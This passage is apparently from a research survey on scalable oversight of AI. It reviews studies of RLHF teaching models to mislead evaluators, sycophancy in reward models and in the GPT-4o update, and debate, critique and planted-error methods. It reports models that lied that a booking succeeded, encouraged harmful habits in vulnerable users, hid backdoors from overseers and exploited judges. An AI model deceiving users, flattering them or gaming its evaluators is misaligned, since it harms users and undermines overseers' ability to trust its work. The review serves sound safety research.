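In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading task was close to impossible for the models because the software cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. They estimated that about 87% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model scored the arguments without seeing any of the story, so it could reward them only for sounding right.

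They then fixed the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced the original Llama model with a newer one, and had it reason before answering instead of after. This time, RLHF raised accuracy from about 50% to more than 70%, the opposite of the original result.

When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. The original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, still did not return. That pattern therefore seems to depend on the particular model or prompts as well as on the missing text.

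In their re-examination, Chandna and colleagues had a small computing budget and reran only one of the three settings. They ran no new human study, so nobody knows whether people would have been better or worse at judging the repaired model's mistakes. They found milder faults in the programming task. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not rerun that task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of its result.

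Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed reward was part of the design. They said the reward model lacked the story so that it would imitate real evaluators, who often have no time to check a long source. They also said that cutting off long texts is common in RLHF software, and that they never rewarded the models for deceiving people or instructed them to do so. Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper did not mention that the story was missing. The human judges in the earlier study it drew on had not seen the whole story either, but they had a tool that verified quotations.

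The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as ordinary RLHF, and the critics have the better case on this point. A developer who wanted correct answers would not normally hide the text from both the model and its grader. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often or how much RLHF misleads people in practice.

The measurements of the human evaluators are still valid. They accepted far more wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound right, even though they were trying to catch the errors. The selection formula predicts both the original result and the result after the repair. A reward model without access to the story cannot measure quality, so σ_q is close to zero and training can only improve how the argument sounds. Restoring the story lets the reward model measure quality, so training improves that too.

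The programming result has held up best, because its reward did measure part of what mattered and nobody has overturned the finding. But the study had only ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049).

### Style bias in reward models

The effect of style on current reward models is easier to measure, because researchers can change an answer's style and see how its score changes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had an AI rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier on jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They compared the preferences of reward models and AI judges with the majority vote of three people on each pair of answers.

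The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They tended to give higher scores to answers with more of these five features (an average correlation of +0.36), while people tended to like those answers less (−0.12). For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people more than half the time.

The training data suggests how reward models can favor these features more than people do, even though they learn from human choices. When one answer in a pair was structured as a list and the other was not, labelers had chosen the structured one 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model with no other information about the pair would score the structured answer about 0.64 points higher, since σ(0.64) ≈ 0.655. Always picking the higher-scoring answer would then select the structured one every time, which removes the variation in the labelers' choices.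 In the tests, models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of cases.

Most people also preferred the list, so the models' preference for structure was not far from theirs. The training data favoured jargon only 54.4% of the time, but that may have been enough to teach reward models a preference for jargon that people in a controlled comparison did not share.

Developers have known about the bias towards length for years and have tried to remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one that led a public leaderboard. They gave each model a wrong answer and a correct answer to a school maths problem. The correct answer was either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. An older model scored the padded answers higher. Several newer ones had overcorrected and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long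 correct one.

Other biases remained too:

- All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average.
- If a user suggested a wrong answer, the models agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases, even though the researchers counted only questions that the model got right without the suggestion.
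- Scores rose or fell slightly with how much an answer resembled the writing of particular AI models. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some of them.

Selecting the answers evaluators prefer is harmful when they penalize hedging. A model that learns to drop its hedges becomes more convincing but no more accurate, and evaluators lose a useful warning about where to look for errors.

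Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases after training. They identified the direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates, for example, hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it before the model computed its score. This worked for length and hedging with little loss of overall accuracy, but not for agreement with the user, because removing the tendency to agree with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones.

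Shapira and colleagues measured the same problem differently. For each prompt in which a user stated a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as their theory predicts.

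Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. The answers got shorter, but the model became more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. When it was trained without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy did not change.

A developer could easily miss a bias that a correction has moved rather than removed. Reward models are usually tested on a fixed set of answers, but training produces new answers that look different. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on the fixed set can distinguish a bias that is gone from one that has moved elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. To tell the difference, the developer has to train a model or select answers with the corrected reward, then measure the length, confidence,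 flattery and correctness of the results. The researchers surveyed 30 published remedies and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had worked.

Some newer benchmarks do test the hard cases. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes one made up of pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that rewards only length and formatting would fail it.

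Replacing human labelers with AI does not remove the bias either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of an AI that followed Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. Those principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but the reward model still rewarded it. The AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

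### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an updated version of GPT-4o that had learned to flatter its users. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version praised bad ideas, validated people's doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users complained at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release was finished.

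OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of the cause. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that this was the first time the company had added such a reward and that he considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

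The tests before the release erred in the same direction as the training. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, and they liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports from interviews with employees that these users also came back more often. User approval, which had helped train the update, therefore also helped get it released. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy that could have counted against their approval.

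Before the release, OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to validate users. The company released the update anyway because the numbers looked good, and later called this the wrong decision. In this case, a few people who knew what to look for oversaw the model better than a much larger group who were asked only what they liked.

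The episode is good evidence that optimizing for approval can make a real product worse, but weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and did not publish a comparison with and without the thumbs data. The problem also predates the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that the March version OpenAI restored was itself too sycophantic.

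It also provides little evidence about paid annotators, whose judgments are used in ordinary RLHF. Annotators follow instructions, usually compare answers to someone else's question, and have no personal stake in the reply, whereas users can choose to click a button to rate an answer to their own question, often about their own ideas. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, plausibly but without testing it, that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it.

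Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied the risks of training on user feedback before the GPT-4o episode, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Carroll later helped re-examine Wen and colleagues' study, whose critics accept that training on user feedback can produce misleading behaviour. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers repeatedly retrained a small Llama model on ratings from other AI models that played the users.

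In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A real customer would discover the problem at the airport, after the rating had already been added to the training data.

In another experiment, users asked for support with harmful habits, and only some of them rewarded the model for encouraging the habit. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. The researchers had described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent, which made them easy to spot, so real users might be harder to single out. But the retrained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and an average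 rating across all users would hardly reflect bad advice given to 2% of them.

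## Whether AI assistance restores the evaluator's judgment

A maintainer who has overlooked a duplicated function can confirm the problem within a minute if someone names the original and its file. Most proposals for helping evaluators depend on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. An AI would search for flaws, and the person would confirm or reject what it found.

In critique, an AI lists what it thinks is wrong with a piece of work. In debate, two AIs defend opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Other methods split a task into parts that a person can manage, or send each case to whichever of the person or the AI is more likely to get it right. But the AI's help can also be wrong. People already accept more wrong answers from models that RLHF has trained to sound right, and the AI helping them is usually one of these models.

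### Critics that point out errors

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained models to describe the problems in AI-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the AI's critique to a human one 63% of the time. By the evaluators' count, the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

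The number of bugs caught is better evidence than the 63% preference rate, since people can prefer a mistaken critique. The critics sometimes invented bugs, which could lead a reviewer to "fix" correct code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones, so the people mainly helped by filtering out false alarms.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later examined when a critic helps. One AI wrote a solution and argued for it, and a second AI said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The study compared this with consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the AI that wrote the solution. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. All the judges were AI models, so the study provides no direct evidence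 about human judges.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | 1.4 (not significant) |
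| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

The gains are in macro-F1, a score that penalises a judge for always giving the same verdict. For the verdict "correct", let P be the share of those verdicts that are right and R the share of correct solutions that receive it. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 65% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is right 65% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.39.

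Where the critic helped, it did so mainly by making judges less likely to accept wrong solutions. Their false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. For training, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer correct ones, because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to give more of them.

Three of the five pairings gained, and the size of the gap between debater and judge does not explain which ones. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed,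 but with one it did so in only 16% to 31%.

Nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument changed very few verdicts. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit from one independent critique, at lower cost. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Their condition is also hard to check, because testing whether the critic beats the judge requires ground truth, which is missing where the condition matters most.

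### Routing questions to people or to the AI

People can help a stronger AI if they make different mistakes from it, an idea known as complementarity. Xu and colleagues tested this with 1,886 questions from nine sources, on specialist knowledge, factual claims, long texts and the detection of deception. More than 420 people recruited online and GPT-5-mini, a small model, answered the questions. The researchers excluded one source from the main analysis because the AI got 98% of it right, and reported results on 952 of the remaining questions.

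The AI was right on 68.9% of these, and the majority human answer was right on 49.9%. People did better on only one source, a deception test, where they got one more question right out of 60.

The AI was wrong and the people were right on 8.9% of items, so someone who always knew whom to trust could have reached about 78% accuracy. The best method that Xu and colleagues tried reached 69.3%, only 0.4 points above the AI alone, or about four questions in 952. They estimated that the study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the true gain could well be zero.

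Their methods relied on how confident the AI and the people said they were. The researchers used a separate set of questions to turn this stated confidence into estimated chances of being right. The simplest rule kept the AI's answer if its estimated chance was above a threshold and otherwise used the human one. But the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and on the deception tests its confidence gave no indication of whether its answer was correct. The rules left between 93% and 99% of the questions to the AI.

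People could correct only about 29% of the AI's errors, and the routing captured less than a twentieth of those. The routing was therefore a larger obstacle than the headline figure suggests.

Xu and colleagues then tried helping people with the questions where the AI's confidence was lowest by showing them its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 test questions, this raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question.

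Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Weighting these by how often the AI was right gives

0.377 × 17.4 + 0.623 × 5.3 ≈ 6.6 + 3.3 = 9.9 points

which is the whole gain. Two thirds of it came from questions that the AI had already answered correctly, where an overseer adds nothing. Participants also tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

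Splitting questions into parts had more varied results. The AI broke each question into about nine subtasks and handed off the fifth of them it was least sure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual searches, but fell by 42 on graduate-level science. Each figure is based on 30 questions or fewer. There was no gain on deception, because the subtasks left out the question of whether the AI was behaving deceptively. For a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be acting suspiciously, the model produced only subtasks about gardening.

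Xu and colleagues nonetheless see the most promise in deception, because people and the AI detected different things. People picked up on manipulation and the warning signs of everyday fraud, while the AI was better at detecting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. Better routing could make use of this difference.

All the participants were crowd workers. Specialists would probably correct more of the AI's errors on specialist questions, but the study cannot show how many more. It also used only one small model, whose mistakes and confidence may not resemble those of the strongest current systems.

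### Confirmation bias

People who have seen an AI's answer and know the AI is usually right no longer judge the question with an open mind. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this, with questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. Each question had two possible answers. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

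In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with a GPT-3.5 chatbot, and answered again. Half of them also read arguments for both answers before the discussion. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the chatbot's original answer. The arguments made no significant difference overall. They seemed to help when the chatbot was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis.

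In 72 conversations, the participant ended up right even though the chatbot's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the chatbot simply switched to the correct answer. In 40, the participant drew contradictory statements out of the chatbot or pieced the answer together by questioning it in several ways. The rest were due to slips, luck or prior knowledge.

Recchia and colleagues point out that skill at catching contradictions helps a judge only when the model contradicts itself. If a more capable model gave a consistent but false account, a judge relying on that skill would find nothing wrong.

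In the second experiment, which gave people more time and better tools, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched it online for about 20 minutes without AI. Half also received GPT-4's list of things to check. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help.

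Doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who found support for any one of the AI's claims became surer of its conclusion. An answer can contain five true statements and one false step, so someone who checks only the true statements can be reassured about a wrong conclusion.

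Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 for people who saw only the AI's answer. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer seems to have pulled both weak and strong participants towards the AI's own score of 75%. The group was small and the experimenters did not assign people to it at random, so this is only weak evidence that good judges should form a view before they see the AI's.

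These results also change how to read the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a chatbot outscored both the chatbot alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that on factual questions, participants did worse when they talked to the chatbot for more than one turn. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the chatbot. That strategy beats either party alone without anyone catching a mistake, and it stops working once the AI knows everything the person knows. Participants may also have talked longer when the questions were hard, so the reanalysis does not prove that questioning the chatbot was useless.

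Wider research on human–AI teams is consistent with this. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments in a 2024 paper, which Recchia and colleagues summarise, and found that teams did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI. Teams usually beat both when the person was better than the AI, but they usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, which is the case that oversight has to deal with.

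### Debates with human judges

Debate is supposed to counter this bias by giving the judge a reason to doubt each answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgments from people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each claim, participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements, and chose again. About half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

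Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. It did not rise in a consultancy condition, where participants questioned a single AI that defended one of the statements (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The AI defended the false statement half the time, so a participant who always believed it would score 50%.

The improvement is statistically significant, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is not impressive. The percentages correspond to 92 judges, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, so the judges could still have been guessing. This group also happened to start below 50%, and some judges might have improved on a second try without any debate. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, got 85% of the same questions right without debate. People who asked an AI would have done far better than those who judged the debates if the AI was trying to be truthful, but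 debate is meant for cases where nobody can assume that it is.

Carro and colleagues had more success when they combined judges' independent votes, weighted by confidence, which raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate added nothing. Judges who were at least 85% sure after the debate were right 75% of the time. Only 28% were that sure, but a developer could keep their judgments and send the rest to an expert. Among AI judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite significant.

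*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, also found that people judged more accurately after debate than after consultancy. Among participants who held mainstream views and stayed wrong, consultancy raised confidence by 20% and debate by 10%.

In both studies, the alternative to debate is an AI that often argues for something false. A harder test would compare debate with an AI that gives its best answer, as a chatbot normally does. When Recchia and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no published experiment in which a method with human judges had beaten a modern AI used this way.

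### Whether truth is easier to defend

Debate can only work if the truth gives a debater some advantage. A simple way to write this uses the same curve that links scores to choices in RLHF:

P(judge picks the true side) = σ(t + s_true − s_false)

Here t is the advantage of defending the truth, and the two s terms are how persuasive each side is for other reasons. If both sides are equally persuasive, the s terms cancel and only t matters. If t is small, a modest difference between the s terms is enough to decide the verdict.

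In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) directly measured the effect of rhetoric. They had AI models debate who was guilty in four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Each of 369 participants read one debate and said who they thought was guilty.

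The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used them, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. No single trick had a significant effect. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an average attempt would probably have a smaller effect.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But every debate about a given story used the same order, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and the two where the true side spoke first may just have been easier.

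Together these figures put accuracy at about 52%, which corresponds to a t of only 0.08. A shift of 8.6 points around an even split corresponds to a difference in s of about 0.35. If only the false side used tricks, the true side would win about 43% of the verdicts under the formula, and if both sides did, its share would return to 52%. This calculation is rough, and the researchers deliberately made the stories hard by choosing the innocent suspect whom readers most often thought guilty, but the truth had very little advantage here for rhetoric to overcome.

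Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may have been more careful readers to begin with, so telling everyone to look for physical evidence might not have the same effect. The 30% of participants who correctly identified which side was using a trick were also less likely to rule for that side.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their apparent beliefs. This would help a judge reach the truth only where those beliefs are correct. The judge in the study was also an AI, and the researchers could not measure accuracy on the questions they used.

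*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations in which an AI or a person, with no opponent, tried to change someone's mind, mostly about British policy questions. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI moved people 4.6 points further than these debaters did. After eight hours of coaching, during which they could study the AI, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

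The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

Accuracy mattered much less. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up when more of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). They failed to detect errors in claims they had just spent about 14 minutes reading, although nobody had asked them to check.

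These findings do not refute debate, because an AI that beats a champion debater has no such advantage over another copy of itself, and that copy can point out false claims the listener would have missed. The participants were also giving opinions on policy, where a change of mind is not necessarily a mistake. The findings count much more strongly against consultancy, and against any arrangement in which an AI explains its own answer to the person who has to approve it.

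Even in a debate, the number of claims could be a problem. If each side made 37, the judge would have 74 to weigh, and the honest side might not have room to answer every false one. Strict length limits could help, since they removed the AI's advantage over people in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. Carro's debaters had only 100 words per turn, but that experiment did not compare different limits.

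### Overseeing more capable systems

Any of these methods could work today and fail with stronger AI. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games in which one AI model oversees another that tries to defeat it. In one game, for example, a model hides a backdoor in a program and the overseer inspects the code. The researchers measured general ability in Elo points, as in chess. If a game depended only on general ability, an overseer 400 points behind would win with probability

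1 / (1 + 10^(400/400)) ≈ 9%

The estimated success rates for oversight at this gap were 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt, 10.0% for hidden backdoors, 13.5% for the party game Mafia and 51.7% for debate. All fell further against stronger systems. The estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every one has to succeed, so three steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed only 73% of the time.

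Debate did best because stronger debaters fooled the judge no more often than weaker ones, while stronger judges were right more often. That is encouraging, but the questions stayed equally hard throughout. Recchia and colleagues object that the stronger judges may just have known more of the answers, which would not help with a question that no judge can answer. A method that fails almost half the time is also far less reliable than people expect aircraft or nuclear reactors to be, the comparison Engels and colleagues use.

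Researchers have also begun to train models through debate, where a weakness in the judge matters more because the debaters can learn to exploit it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested debate training with a model that proposes a solution, a critic that attacks it and an AI judge. In the paper, Carro and colleagues report what they call the first evidence that such training leads to less exploitation of the judge than ordinary training on AI feedback. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge.

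## Checks that do not depend on how the work reads

A debate judge still has to decide which side to believe, and a persuasive debater can exploit that. Other checks leave much less room for persuasion because they depend on a fact someone already knows or a calculation anyone can repeat.

### Planted errors

The most direct way to find out whether evaluators notice errors is to plant some. An experimenter collects human and AI works that experts have checked at length and found sound. In each of a random sample, the experimenter changes one important detail, such as the notice period in a contract, and leaves the rest unchanged. Evaluators then see all the works in random order, say whether each is acceptable, and explain what is wrong with any they reject. Because the altered works read almost exactly like the originals, evaluators can't find the errors by judging how well the prose is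 written.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A panel of tax advisers reads 200 memos, half by people and half by an AI. Fifty of them, 25 of each kind, contain a planted error. The panel names the right source for 102 of the 200 memos, which is no better than guessing, and when it sees memos in pairs, it prefers the AI's 65% of the time. Its verdicts on the memos are:

| | 50 memos with a planted error | 150 sound memos |
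|---|---|---|
| Rejected, with the right reason if there was an error | 44 | 12 |
| Accepted | 6 | 138 |

The panel found 88% of the planted errors and missed 12%. It also rejected 8% of the sound memos. A report on the panel needs both the detection rate and the false positive rate, since a panel that objected to every line would find every error.

If 10% of the AI's memos contain a serious error in ordinary use, the share among the memos that the panel accepts is

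(0.10 × 0.12) / (0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.92) ≈ 1.4%

The panel removes most of the errors without knowing who wrote each memo. Shekar's lay readers accepted 87% of the low-accuracy medical answers and 95% of the high-accuracy ones. Readers who accepted faulty and sound memos at those rates would reduce the share of faulty memos only from 10% to about 9% among those they accept.

METR's golden baseline is one half of such a test. Planted errors are the other half, but they cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and an AI's own errors may be harder to spot. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted far more wrong answers after the model had learned to argue well, so a panel that did well with one model needs a new test for the next. The best errors to plant are probably real AI errors that someone later discovered.

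People who expect planted errors may also read more carefully. An employer can reduce this effect by planting a few errors in ordinary work, provided that someone removes them before a client sees them. The "sound" works may also contain errors that the first experts missed, so someone should recheck each supposed false alarm in case the panel was right.

### Ruling answers out

Planting errors works only if someone can certify that the original is sound. For some problems no single person can, because the answer depends on several specialities. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, start from the fact that a specialist may still be able to rule out an answer. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what is wrong.

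Their method applies to questions with K possible answers, exactly one of which is right. Each answer has its own specialist. For each question, the researcher picks one of the K specialists at random and asks whether that specialist's answer is right. If the specialist says yes, the researcher has the full solution; otherwise, the researcher knows only that this one answer is wrong.

That is enough to estimate how accurate an AI model is. Take the questions on which the specialist said no, and let A be the model's accuracy and r the share of questions on which the ruled-out answer is the one the model gave. When the model is right, nobody rules out its answer. When it is wrong, its answer is one of K − 1 wrong ones, each equally likely to be the one that the specialist ruled out. So

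r = (1 − A) / (K − 1), and therefore A = 1 − (K − 1) × r

If each question has four possible answers and specialists rule out the model's answer on 5% of the questions, the model's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 85%. The researcher can calculate this without knowing the right answer to any of the questions.

Yin and colleagues show that an estimate from ruled-out answers needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many questions as one from full solutions to be equally precise, where K is the number of possible answers and A is the accuracy. At 85% accuracy, that is about 3.4 times as many with four possible answers and 10.4 times as many with ten. In practice the researcher also gets some full solutions, since the randomly chosen specialist says yes about once in K questions, and the paper gives formulas for combining the two kinds of evidence. Yin and colleagues also used the estimate to guide an automatic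 search for better AI agents, and report that this improved the agents' performance.

The formula depends on each wrong answer being equally likely to be ruled out. Suppose the model is wrong on 15% of the questions and always picks the same tempting wrong answer on those. An even draw rules out that answer a third of the time, which gives the 5% above and a correct accuracy estimate of 85%. If specialists choose what to rule out, they will tend to pick something obviously absurd and may rule out the tempting answer only a tenth of the time. The rate then falls to 1.5%, and the formula overestimates the model's accuracy at 95.5%. If they rule out the tempting answer 60% of the time instead, the rate rises to 9% and the estimate falls to 73%.

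Yin and colleagues avoid this by picking the specialist at random, so nobody chooses which answer to examine. A hospital with plenty of cardiologists but no rheumatologist could not follow this procedure, and its estimate would be wrong by an unknown amount.

Random selection also doesn't protect against specialists' mistakes. If they wrongly raise the ruled-out rate by one percentage point, the estimate falls by K − 1 points. The opposite mistake is worse for oversight. If the model's tempting wrong answer also convinces the specialist responsible for it, that specialist will say yes, and the researcher will record the answer as the correct solution.

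The method also needs a complete list of possible answers, so it can work for a diagnosis or a multiple-choice question but not for a legal memo or a short story.

### AI judges trained to agree with experts

For work that has no such list, someone has to assess the quality of the whole answer, and experts do not have time to read everything that AI systems write. One response is to build an AI judge that reproduces experts' verdicts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI builds such judges.

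The company first interviews senior practitioners about specific AI answers, asking what they noticed and what would have changed their minds. A small group turns the interviews into written standards with rating scales. Other experts then apply the standards to a set of AI answers. When two of them disagree, a senior expert decides, and the company revises any standard that keeps causing disagreement. If experts differ for deeper reasons, a larger group considers the case and votes if necessary.

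Engineers build the AI judge only after that. They compare its verdicts with the experts', adjust it where agreement is lowest, and stop when it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other or when it no longer improves. They never change the experts' labels to fit the judge.

In the first trial, which covered AI answers about the news, Goldfarb and colleagues measured agreement between experts with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. On answers set aside for testing, two experts reached 0.83 and 0.69 for the quality of the sources cited and 0.72 for neutrality. They agreed much more closely than physicians or law professors did about particular answers, which suggests that written standards help.

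The AI judge's agreement with the experts' consensus, measured by F1, was 0.81 and 0.97 for sources and 0.86 for neutrality. The debate study used the same measure, averaged across its two verdicts. F1 does not correct for chance agreement, so these scores are not comparable with the alphas. If 95% of the items deserved a certain label, a judge that applied it to every item would score 0.97. The better evidence is that general AI models without this preparation did substantially worse on every measure of source quality, and that rewriting their instructions did not close the gap.

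A judge that agrees closely with experts can still be wrong where the experts are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mistaken belief shared by the experts makes 10% of their labels wrong. One AI judge copies the labels, so it agrees with the experts 100% of the time and is right 90% of the time. Another is always right, so it agrees with them only 90% of the time. Engineers who follow the procedure would keep the first judge and try to make the second agree more with the experts.

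Goldfarb and colleagues partly address this by citing research by Kahneman and Klein, who found that experts' intuition is reliable where the subject has regular patterns and the experts have had long practice with feedback. Experts are much less reliable at long-range political prediction, where feedback is scarce. An AI judge should therefore be most useful in fields where experts regularly find out that they were wrong.

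Planting errors in works would be a good further test of such judges. An AI judge can read thousands of altered works cheaply, and the experimenter knows where the errors are without relying on expert opinion. Independent researchers should run this test, since Forum AI has an interest in the result. Goldfarb and colleagues similarly argue that AI developers cannot credibly grade their own products.

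### Proofs that a computer checks

A computer can check whether a mathematical argument is valid without relying on anyone's opinion of it. A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic, in a language that a program can check. Lean is the most popular such language among mathematicians.

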